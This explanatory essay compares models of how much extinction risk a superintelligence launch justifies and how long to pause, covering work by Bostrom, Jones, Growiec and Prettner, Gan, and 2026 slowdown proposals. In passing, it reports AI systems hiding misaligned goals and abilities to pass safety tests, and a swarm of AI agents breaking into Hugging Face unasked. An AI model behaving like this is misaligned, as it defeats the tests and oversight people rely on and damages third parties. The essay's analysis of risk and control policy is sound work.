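Most of the pauses Bostrom recommends end after 3.6 months or 1.3 years, because safety progress suddenly slows at those points. For example, if the risk is 50 percent now and falls by a tenth each year, it will be 30 percent when the system is ready in five years. Bostrom then recommends pausing for 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 15 percent.

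If people could also choose how fast to develop the system, Bostrom finds that they should often develop it quickly and then pause before launch, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and development would normally take ten years, with safety progress of 5 percent a year. Developers who worked at the normal speed and then paused for 1.3 years would launch at a risk of 16 percent. If they could finish the system immediately and then paused for the same time, they would launch ten years earlier, at a risk of 26 percent. The second course is better in Bostrom's model.

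This conclusion is sensitive to the exaggerated death rate. In the model, 22 percent of people die during the ten extra years, which outweighs a fall in catastrophe risk from 26 to 16 percent. At the actual death rate, only about 7 or 8 percent would die, so the slower course would give people longer lives on average. Hurrying is still slightly better if people discount the future at 3 percent and expect life to become twice as good, but largely because they want the better life sooner.

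The argument for a pause just before deployment is more robust, because moving the launch by a year or so has little effect on deaths from other causes. This argument depends mainly on the burst of safety progress. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect one, but he assumed the rates of progress, which nobody has measured. The pause also requires developers to be able to stop once they have the system. He says the leading developer, if it can be identified, is only a few months ahead of its competitors, so one company acting alone might have to end its pause before the first 16 months were over.

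### Changes in the death rate

The best length for a pause depends on whether the death rate changes during it. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be an increase, because weaker AI could cause harm sooner than new medicines could reach most patients.

Suppose the system is ready today with a 95 percent risk of catastrophe, and safety progress follows the schedule in the table above. The best pause is 6.3 years at the normal death rate and 5 years if that rate doubles. If the death rate instead falls immediately to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause is about 25 years, or 41 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3.

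A credible promise of better medicine would be enough to justify a longer wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. Their chance of dying over the next 50 years would then be lower than their current chance of dying over ten. Since most of them could expect to live that long, they might choose to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal.

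One reader complained that the paper treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The complaint is fair, because that likelihood could change the best length of delay by decades. Another reader proposed preserving people's brains after death in the hope that a later superintelligence could revive them, so that a delay would do much less harm to those who die during it. Bostrom replied that current preservation methods might already be good enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

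### Launching after a safety test

In all of these calculations, people know how dangerous the launch is. Bostrom also considers a case in which they know only that the risk, when the system becomes ready, is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk.

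If the risk stayed the same throughout, the chance of passing five tests in a row would be 59 percent for a system with a 10 percent risk, 33 percent for one with a 20 percent risk, and about 1 in 3,000 for one with an 80 percent risk. The tests are therefore good at detecting a disastrous system but poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

People who can run such tests should launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. In the version where the system is five years away and safety progress until then is 10 percent a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In other versions, testing shortens the pause because good results make further waiting unnecessary.

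Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if those in charge are willing to act on the results. The results could also be misleading. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, may hide both its goals and its abilities. The most dangerous systems might then be the best at passing the tests, whereas in Bostrom's model they are the most likely to fail.

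### Future generations and other things people care about

Häggström's main objection is that the paper ignores everyone who might live in the future. He finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others that future people matter. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, similarly argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct.

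His claim follows from the paper's first formula. If medieval alchemists had made an elixir with a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, drinking it would have raised life expectancy. On the view the paper adopts, the loss of every later generation would not have counted as a reason against drinking it.

Bostrom replies that he thinks this view may deserve some weight alongside others, but he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it helps to work out what each view implies separately. He also argues that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

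Even a little concern for future people changes the results considerably. One reader recalculated the waits for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chance of survival. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Their life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19 to 6 percent.

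Readers disagree about whether ordinary people would make this sacrifice. Habryka thinks almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to have a happy life. Another reader points to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked directly did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But people could want a longer wait without considering extinction uniquely bad, as long as they thought it was worse than the deaths of everyone now alive would make it.

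The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit adds that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also wish for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, or for a world they can understand. Bostrom answers that grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may also accept an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, and that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He accepts that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not written.

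### The 97 percent limit as a licence to gamble

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of people the launch is expected to kill. One reader used this to construct a lottery that would kill 97 percent of humanity at random and give the rest 1,400 years each, raising average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Nearly everyone would consider this monstrous, even though the survivors could rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody.

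Bostrom replied that his formula shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He thought the point about life expectancy worth making because some opponents of AI had implied the opposite. He added that killing people might be morally different from letting technology continue, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

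His first point is correct, but it doesn't answer the reader's main objection, because a rise in average life expectancy can hide an outcome that almost nobody wants. The later models don't solve this problem either. They include impatience and risk aversion, but the value of a launch still depends on the lives of the people it affects, and the end of humanity isn't counted as an additional loss.

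The limit also depends on what a failed launch would do. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could accept a higher chance of building one than of dying from it. Another reader fears an outcome worse than death, in which a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the limit would drop from 97 to 49 percent.

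### The assumption of 1,400 years

Bostrom concedes that he chose the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily. The exact number affects launch timing less than one might expect. The table uses the earlier example, with a 50 percent starting risk, safety progress of 10 percent a year and no discounting.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Launch when risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
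| 60 years | 7% | 20 years |
| 100 years | 12% | 14 years |
| 200 years | 16% | 11 years |
| 1,400 years | 19% | 9.5 years |
| Unlimited | 20% | 9 years |

Extending lives beyond about 200 years barely changes the best date for superintelligence. But if AI would add only a few decades of life, people should wait about twice as long. The important question is therefore whether superintelligence would largely stop ageing, and Bostrom assumes it would.

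Another assumption is that everyone benefits. One reader objected that rich people or powerful countries might keep the new medicine for themselves. If only 3,000 billionaires got 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and any extinction risk above roughly 1 in 80,000 would make the launch a mistake. The number of people who benefit matters much more than whether they live for 1,400 years or 14,000. If half of humanity benefited, launching now would still be better than never launching at any extinction risk below 94 percent.

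### Consent

Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He expects most people to reject even a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life.

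When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that anyone can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. He expects the decision process to be neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it more useful to ask how people might influence it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison still doesn't fit, because launching superintelligence would affect eight billion people rather than one patient, and many of them would be better off waiting. Half the world's people are younger than about 31, so even a purely selfish majority might vote for a later date than Bostrom's average implies.

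Bostrom says that the paper's analysis does not, on its own, imply any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Kulveit expects people to quote the paper as general support for speeding up despite its disclaimer, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Quoting it that way would leave out half of his advice, since in most of his models with a substantial risk, the best choice is to hold back a finished system for months or years. Häggström dreads policymakers reading the paper, and thinks that Bostrom, by limiting the analysis to people now alive, has left himself a way to disown a reckless conclusion.

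## How much risk an economic planner would accept

Bostrom measures the benefit of superintelligence mainly in years of life, while economists who study the same choice usually start from income. Their models include a planner, an imaginary person who decides for all of society. The planner estimates how much well-being people get from what they consume each year, adds it up over all years while giving later years less weight, and picks the policy with the highest expected total. This makes it easy to see which policy follows from which assumptions, though no real government decides this way.

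### Running AI for a limited time

The best-known model of this kind comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version in 2024. Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but that each year of using it has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The planner decides how many years to run the AI, and people keep the living standard they have reached when it stops.

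To compare income with survival, Jones needs a price for a year of life. He uses a typical American estimate of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who might live for another 40 years. That comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes. The planner should run the AI for another year as long as

*yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth*

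In the first year, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so a 1 percent risk of death is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. Growth adds 10 percent, so the planner goes ahead. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and the planner stops once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, when the risk cancels out the growth. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists express as a number. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

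| Risk aversion | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the risk in the first year is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, while AI adds only 10 percent, so the planner never starts at any level of risk aversion in the table. Jones says he made up both values. Nobody can currently tell a 1 percent yearly risk from a 2 percent one, so this model can't determine whether to run AI for forty years or not at all.

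### Why extra income justifies so little risk

With risk aversion of 2, well-being in the model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of the present American average. An average American today has a well-being of 6. Doubling her consumption raises it to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9. It can never exceed 7, however much she consumes. Death would reduce it to zero, so she could lose six points but gain at most one from higher consumption.

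Someone with average consumption would therefore accept at most a 14 percent chance of death in exchange for unlimited consumption, since 6 is 86 percent of 7. Someone who consumes half as much would accept 29 percent, someone who consumes twice as much about 7 percent, and someone who consumes ten times as much only 1.4 percent. Jones therefore expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI.

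In his second model, the transition to AI carries a one-off risk, and the planner launches AI if that risk is below a break-even limit. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2 percent a year. At a risk aversion of 2, the limit is 7 percent for a launch that makes consumption infinite overnight. This is half the 14 percent that an average American would accept, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich too, and it provides half of the gain over the whole discounted future.

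### Longer lives

Medical advances change these results far more than greater wealth does. Jones assumes that 1 percent of people die each year, and considers an AI that halves this rate and raises growth to 10 percent. The table shows the highest transition risk the planner would accept. Jones did not publish the values for a risk aversion of 1.5, so they are calculated here from his formula.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
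|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives have such a large effect because they add whole years of well-being, whereas a rich person's well-being in any one year is already near its maximum. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year for impatience and another 1 percent for the chance of dying. At the combined 2 percent, the future is worth 50 years of present well-being. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5 percent and raises that value to 67 years. For that gain alone, the planner would accept a 25 percent risk, since 50 is three quarters of 67. In the bottom rows of the table, higher income adds only a few percentage points to the acceptable risk.

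Giving more weight to the distant future can therefore either lower or raise the limit. With unlimited consumption and risk aversion of 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the limit from 7 to 3 percent if AI brings only income, because the future well-being lost in a catastrophe counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent. Jones also gives a simpler case without discounting, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The planner would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Bostrom's 97 percent comes from the same formula, with lifespans multiplied by 35 instead of doubled.

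### A launch worth delaying

These limits apply when the only alternative is never to launch. Jones notes that delay may be better while safety work is still lowering the risk. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing is the better choice in some cases that the original got wrong.

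Suppose the transition risk is 4 percent, just under the 4.9 percent that a planner with risk aversion of 2 would accept if AI only sped up growth. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, launching now is better than never launching, but waiting 11 years, until the risk has fallen to 1.3 percent, is better still. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about 31 years. If AI also halved the death rate, the planner should launch at once when the risk starts at 4 percent and after 14 years when it starts at 20 percent. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, the best wait at a 20 percent risk is only eight months, because he expects a successful launch to give people 1,400 more years of life.

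### A limit of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a far lower limit on acceptable risk than Jones. P(doom) is the probability that AI causes human extinction. They expect explosive growth only if AI takes over society's main decisions, because people would otherwise slow growth down. In their scheme, AI that people still control raises growth somewhat and carries no extinction risk.

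After a takeover, people could die because the AI had the wrong goals from the start, or because its goals were right at first and it failed to correct them as circumstances changed. In the main case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent, and risk aversion is 1.5. The planner would develop AI only under the following conditions:

| Danger | Condition for developing AI |
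|---|---|
| One-off risk of extinction at takeover | Below 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | At least 196 years after takeover |
| 0.003% risk at takeover, then possible extinction 50 years later | Chance of the later failure below 1.2% |
| Yearly risk that keeps rising as people get richer | Never |

The first three conditions are equivalent. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after 196 years makes up 0.28 percent of the future's value. Everything after 50 years makes up 22 percent, so a 1.2 percent chance of losing it reduces the expected total by nearly 0.28 percent. In each case, the planner is willing to lose 0.28 percent of the future's value because AI-driven growth adds only that much.

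It adds so little because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set well-being to zero at subsistence, the least a person can consume and survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. In their model, people this far above subsistence have almost nothing left to gain from more income, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For an average American, that values each year of life at $17 million, and 40 years at nearly $700 million.

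Switching to Jones's valuation of life alone raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The result is extremely sensitive to risk aversion, as Growiec and Prettner say, with a limit of 45 percent when risk aversion is 1 and about 0.001 percent when it is 2. But much of that sensitivity comes from their high valuation of life. In Jones's model, which has much slower growth, the limit is still 4.9 percent when risk aversion is 2.

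### What society should pay for safety

If nobody can stop AI, the planner can still pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner estimate the share of consumption that people should be willing to give up every year, forever, to be certain of a good outcome. They use a risk aversion of 1 because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything or refuse to build AI.

| Danger avoided | Share of consumption worth paying each year |
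|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% risk at takeover | 87.5% |
| 10% risk at takeover and a further 10% risk 50 years later | 94% |
| 1% risk at takeover and a further 1% risk 50 years later | 25% |

Paying 87.5 percent of their income would leave people with an eighth of it, but at 30 percent growth they would regain their present standard of living within about seven years. Under the same assumptions, the planner would accept a delay of about eight years if it removed the 10 percent risk completely. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and Jones's valuation of life, the acceptable delay rises to 26 years.

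These payments are based on the assumption that enough money would make AI completely safe, but nobody knows whether it would. They also cover only takeover by AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, counts misuse as an existential risk too, for example if AI helped someone design a virus ten times as deadly as Covid that caused no symptoms for three weeks. Preventing misuse might require different spending.

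A more modest calculation still supports much higher spending. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, or about 6 percent of her consumption over 40 years. Growiec and Prettner put current spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of world output, and cite an estimate of about $50 million in 2020. Spending has probably grown since then, but a tenth of a percent of world output would be more than a thousand times the 2020 figure.

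### When standing still is dangerous

Jones's model and Growiec and Prettner's main comparison both assume that a society without AI faces no risk of extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that if dangerous technologies already exist, further progress might produce protection against them and would make people rich enough to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

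Even a small background risk changes the earlier results. If society faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and AI would remove it, Growiec and Prettner's limit rises from 0.28 to 3.5 percent. They reply that AI might instead raise this risk, for example by helping to design deadly pathogens.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish between the danger of being at a certain level of technology and the danger of advancing. Nuclear arsenals are an example of the first kind, because they are dangerous every year they exist. If society will be safe once it develops the right defences, faster progress means fewer dangerous years. It may raise the yearly risk at first but lower the total risk over all time. Somebody who cares mostly about the next few decades may therefore have a better reason to slow down than somebody who cares about the distant future.

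The risk from an experiment that could start a pandemic comes from carrying it out, so doing it a year earlier doesn't by itself change the risk. But faster progress raises the total risk if hurrying makes people careless, or if running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another.

The next table combines both dangers, using invented numbers. At normal speed, a society spends 50 years at a dangerous stage, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. To get through this stage, it must also carry out ten experiments, each with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe at normal speed, 4 percent at double speed, and so on.

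| Speed of progress | Risk from time at the dangerous stage | Risk from experiments | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 63% | 10% | 67% |
| Normal | 39% | 18% | 51% |
| One and a half times | 28% | 26% | 47% |
| Double | 22% | 34% | 48% |
| Four times | 12% | 57% | 62% |

The safest speed here is about one and a half times normal. If hurrying did not make the experiments more dangerous, their risk would stay at 18 percent and the fastest speed would be safest. If the society stopped entirely, it would avoid the experiments but eventually suffer a catastrophe anyway. More generally, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the commentary *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate is above zero as long as the present level of technology carries any danger.

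The case for speed also depends on how societies respond to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a good planner to spend more on safety as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk would then rise at first and later fall. But if safety policy improves only with time, faster technological progress can increase the total risk. For example, if institutional learning halves the danger of any given technology every decade, a technology that arrives ten years early is twice as dangerous.

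Like MacAskill's argument about stagnation, this one applies only partly to delaying AI alone, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version concerns speeding up all technology equally. It applies more directly to AI systems already in use. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slower development gives each deployed model more time to cause harm, while the danger of training its successors stays the same unless safety research reduces it.

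### Adopting a technology while still learning about it

In the models so far, the planner knows the size of the risk. According to Gan, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and Joshua Gans (2025) study how fast to adopt a technology while society is still learning what harm it does. Acemoglu and Lensman's main result, according to Jones, is that slow adoption can be best if some of the harm is irreversible.

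Suppose a new technology would bring benefits of $1 billion a year for twenty years. It has a 20 percent chance of doing hidden damage, which scientists will discover in two years even if nobody uses the technology. If they find damage, people will stop using the technology. The table gives the expected value of adopting now and of waiting for the result.

| Damage, if there is any | Adopt now | Wait two years |
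|---|---|---|
| Permanent, costing $50 billion | $6.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Repairable for $5 billion | $15.4 billion | $14.4 billion |

Waiting is better if the damage is permanent, because people can still adopt the technology later but cannot undo the harm. But if the damage can only be discovered through use, waiting achieves nothing. Postponing full adoption for two years would then be worth $4.8 billion, less than adopting immediately. A two-year trial in 1 percent of the country would be worth about $14.3 billion, because it would reveal the damage at a hundredth of the cost.

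*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Koh and Sanguanmoo, considers developers who learn about a technology both by advancing it, which is risky because they can't undo an advance, and by waiting, which delays benefits that people want. The regulator doesn't know exactly how a developer learns or what the developer wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far development may advance and changes as evidence comes in. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would not later want to abandon.

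One argument holds that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a lot from more powerful systems without significant harm. This is a fair point about those systems, but it's weaker for superintelligence, because nobody can test that on 1 percent of the world first. Limiting the speed of development would help only if less capable systems showed in advance what the next ones would do.

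### From 0.28 percent to 97 percent

Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent and Bostrom's 97 percent are both the highest risk worth taking when the only alternative is never to launch. The table shows which assumptions explain the difference. In the starting case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent, risk aversion over income is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Only people now alive count, and they have 40 years left on average. Each later row changes only one assumption from the starting case.

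| Assumption changed | AI raises only income | AI also extends remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 16% | 54% |
| No discounting | 16% | 98% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 9% | 50% |
| Future people count too, and the population stays the same size | 16% | 16% |
| A year of life is worth 430 years of consumption | 0.27% | 44% |

Growiec and Prettner's result nearly matches the bottom-left figure in the table, and Bostrom's nearly matches the 98 percent in the second row. His simplest case gives 97 percent because it leaves out the rise in income. The two analyses differ most in what AI provides. In this table, an AI that provides only wealth never justifies a risk above 16 percent, while one that largely stops ageing justifies at least 44 percent if only people now alive count.

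As in Bostrom's model, discounting greatly reduces the value of a very long life but has little effect when the benefit is income within a normal lifetime. Risk aversion has a smaller effect in the right-hand column because it applies to income, and the planner still counts each extra year of life in full.

If a planner counts future people and the population stays the same size, longer lives add no value. When one person lives for 1,400 years instead of 40, the people who would have taken her place are never born, so the total number of years lived doesn't change. If births continued as before, the population would grow and the extra years would count again. A planner who counted future people equally and didn't discount the future at all would accept almost no risk for higher income, since ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway.

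### Facts and value judgements

The two columns differ mostly on a factual question, whether AI could largely stop ageing. Evidence could also show how much AI raises growth and whether it reduces other risks.

The value of a year of life is partly a factual matter too. Economists estimate it from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work, and the usual estimates are far below the $700 million per life implied by the 0.28 percent limit. Growiec and Prettner say that studies of behaviour also support a risk aversion above 1. But these studies cover choices about ordinary incomes, and nobody has had to weigh a risk of extinction against an income a thousand times higher. Growiec and Prettner also warn that their formula uses the same number for how people spread consumption over time and for how willing humanity should be to risk its survival.

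Evidence can't settle whether the well-being of people in a hundred years should count for less than ours, whether a life that never begins is a loss, or whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view would lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

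The acceptable risk also depends on whose attitude to risk the planner adopts. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the actual decision, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks. In their main case, a decision-maker with a risk aversion of 1 instead of 1.5 would accept a 45 percent chance of killing everyone.

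## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI by a year or two

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said their industry should slow down. They had in mind a delay of perhaps a year or two, which is short enough for economists to estimate what it would cost and how much it would improve safety.

### The proposals and their opponents

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow development but did not propose a specific pace.

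Amodei went further in September and asked companies to start improving their models more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI systems were beginning to help build their own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on making AI pursue the goals they intend. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

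The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had already published four options for the United States in August. It recommends starting with the simplest option and moving towards the last, using only one of the two in between.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to frontier models | All computing power serves customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
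| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Safety research is hard to tell from other AI research |
| Allow only older models to help with AI research | Models at least nine months old | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
| Cap each company's risk | 1% existential risk a month | Somebody has to estimate the risk |

For the second option, the group suggests requiring companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that secretly used this computing power to improve its models would then have to share the improvements with its competitors.

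The group considers the cap the best option if the assessors are competent. But 1 percent a month is a very high risk. Per hour, it is about 14,000 times the rate of catastrophic failure that American regulators allow for an aircraft in flight. Three companies that each ran this risk would together reach a total risk of 40 percent after about 17 months and 60 percent after 30.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September essay. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

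Musk's support was also narrower than it sounded. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Customers would then lose those capabilities while companies went on building more dangerous systems and using them internally. The AI Futures Project's pause covers internal models for this reason, and its nine-month rule would probably give the public access to new models before companies could use them for AI research.

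On 30 November Amodei published principles for legislation, though he still opposed a pause. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replied the next day that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he wanted the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

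### Dividing up the computing power

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the losses from such a delay. His model covers the period from when AI can do all of a company's software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. The AI Futures Project supposes that companies at full speed would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of their AI, and that a well-run cap on risk could lower that chance to about 40 percent. It offers these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan bases his scenario on them and says they are judgements, not estimates.

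In the model, a company at full speed devotes half of its computing power to research that makes AI more capable, 45 percent to serving customers and 5 percent to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Because AI speeds up AI research, the company makes half of its progress in the last three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months.

The regulator promises that the combined risk from the three leading companies will never exceed about 5 percent a month, or 1.6 percent per company. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up.

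To keep the first promise, companies need a great deal of safety research. Without any, just running the final model would lead to a loss of control within about eleven days on average. The risk has to fall to a 57th of that level, so it must be halved nearly six times. Each halving takes eight months if safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power, and still takes 2.9 months if it gets all of it, because Gan assumes that twenty times the computing power produces less than three times the progress. At the faster rate, the required halvings would take about 17 months. The original 18 months plus the permitted delay of 12 come to 30, so the two promises are compatible if safety research works as well as assumed.

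Gan's solution is for the company to spend the first year entirely on safety research, without advancing its AI. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so an eighth of the new total is enough to follow the original schedule a year late. The rest is free for safety research or customers. The table compares three versions of this plan.

| Plan | Productivity of safety research needed, relative to the assumed level | Risk at the assumed level | Customer value lost over five years | Customer value lost over two years |
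|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% to safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| One year of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 108% | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

The first plan keeps both promises even if safety research is almost a third less productive than assumed. The second is the cheapest plan that keeps both, but only if safety research is as productive as assumed. The third exceeds the cap.

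Gan's headline result compares an 8 percent risk of catastrophe under the first plan with 75 percent at full speed, but the two figures assume different levels of productivity in safety research. At the level Gan assumes, the risk is 2 percent under the plan and 75 percent at full speed. If safety research is only 69 percent as productive as that, the risk is 8 percent under the plan and, by his formulas, about 88 percent at full speed.

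Under the plan that leaves customers with nothing for two and a half years, they lose only 13 percent of five-year value, because computing power doubles every six months and is a thousand times as large after five years. The last month of service therefore counts for nearly ninety times as much as the first. The loss is still almost twice what customers would have received in the first two years altogether. If the full-speed stretch lasted 36 months instead of 18, they would lose 43 percent under the same plan and about 6 percent under the plan with the smallest loss.

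Gan doesn't convert risk into money or lives. Even if AI would eventually prevent every death, reducing the chance that everyone dies by 0.8 percentage points would make up for a year's delay. The first plan reduces the chance of losing control by 73 points, so it would be worthwhile even if only one loss of control in ten killed everybody. But many people put the risk of losing control far below 75 percent. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed is 5 percent and one loss of control in ten is fatal, the plan reduces the chance of extinction by only about half a point, and the delay could lead to more deaths among people now alive than it prevented.

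### When a further pause stops helping

A pause gives safety research time to protect later models, but the company's current model remains dangerous while everyone waits. Gan compares the two effects:

*value of a month's pause = share of later danger removed by a month's research × danger still ahead − danger of a month at the current level*

He measures danger by adding up the hazard rate over time. At full speed, the total is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of later danger, or about 0.11, while running the first model for a month adds only 0.002. A pause at that point is clearly worthwhile. By month 16, the remaining danger has fallen to about 0.93, and a month of research removes 0.08. Running the current model for a month adds slightly more than that, so pausing is no longer worthwhile.

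The exact turning point depends on how the company uses the computing power it frees. It comes after 14.8 months if everything goes to customers, 15.9 if safety research keeps its usual share, and 16.7 if the freed power goes to safety.

These dates assume that the company keeps running its newest model throughout the pause. The AI Futures Project wants companies to be ready to withdraw a model they catch misbehaving. If a company went back to an older model, waiting would be less dangerous and a late pause could still help.

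Gan's result seems to contradict Bostrom, who advises developing quickly and pausing just before deployment, and the AI Futures Project, which thinks time is most valuable late in development, when smarter AI can help with safety research. They disagree about whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve and whether its early results still apply to later models. If productivity stays constant and early results keep their full value, a year's pause at the start reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. If productivity triples over the period and half of what researchers learn at the start becomes useless by the end, the best time to begin the pause is after about nine months. But that leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30, so choosing the ideal month matters much less than pausing before the last few months.

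### If safety research achieves little

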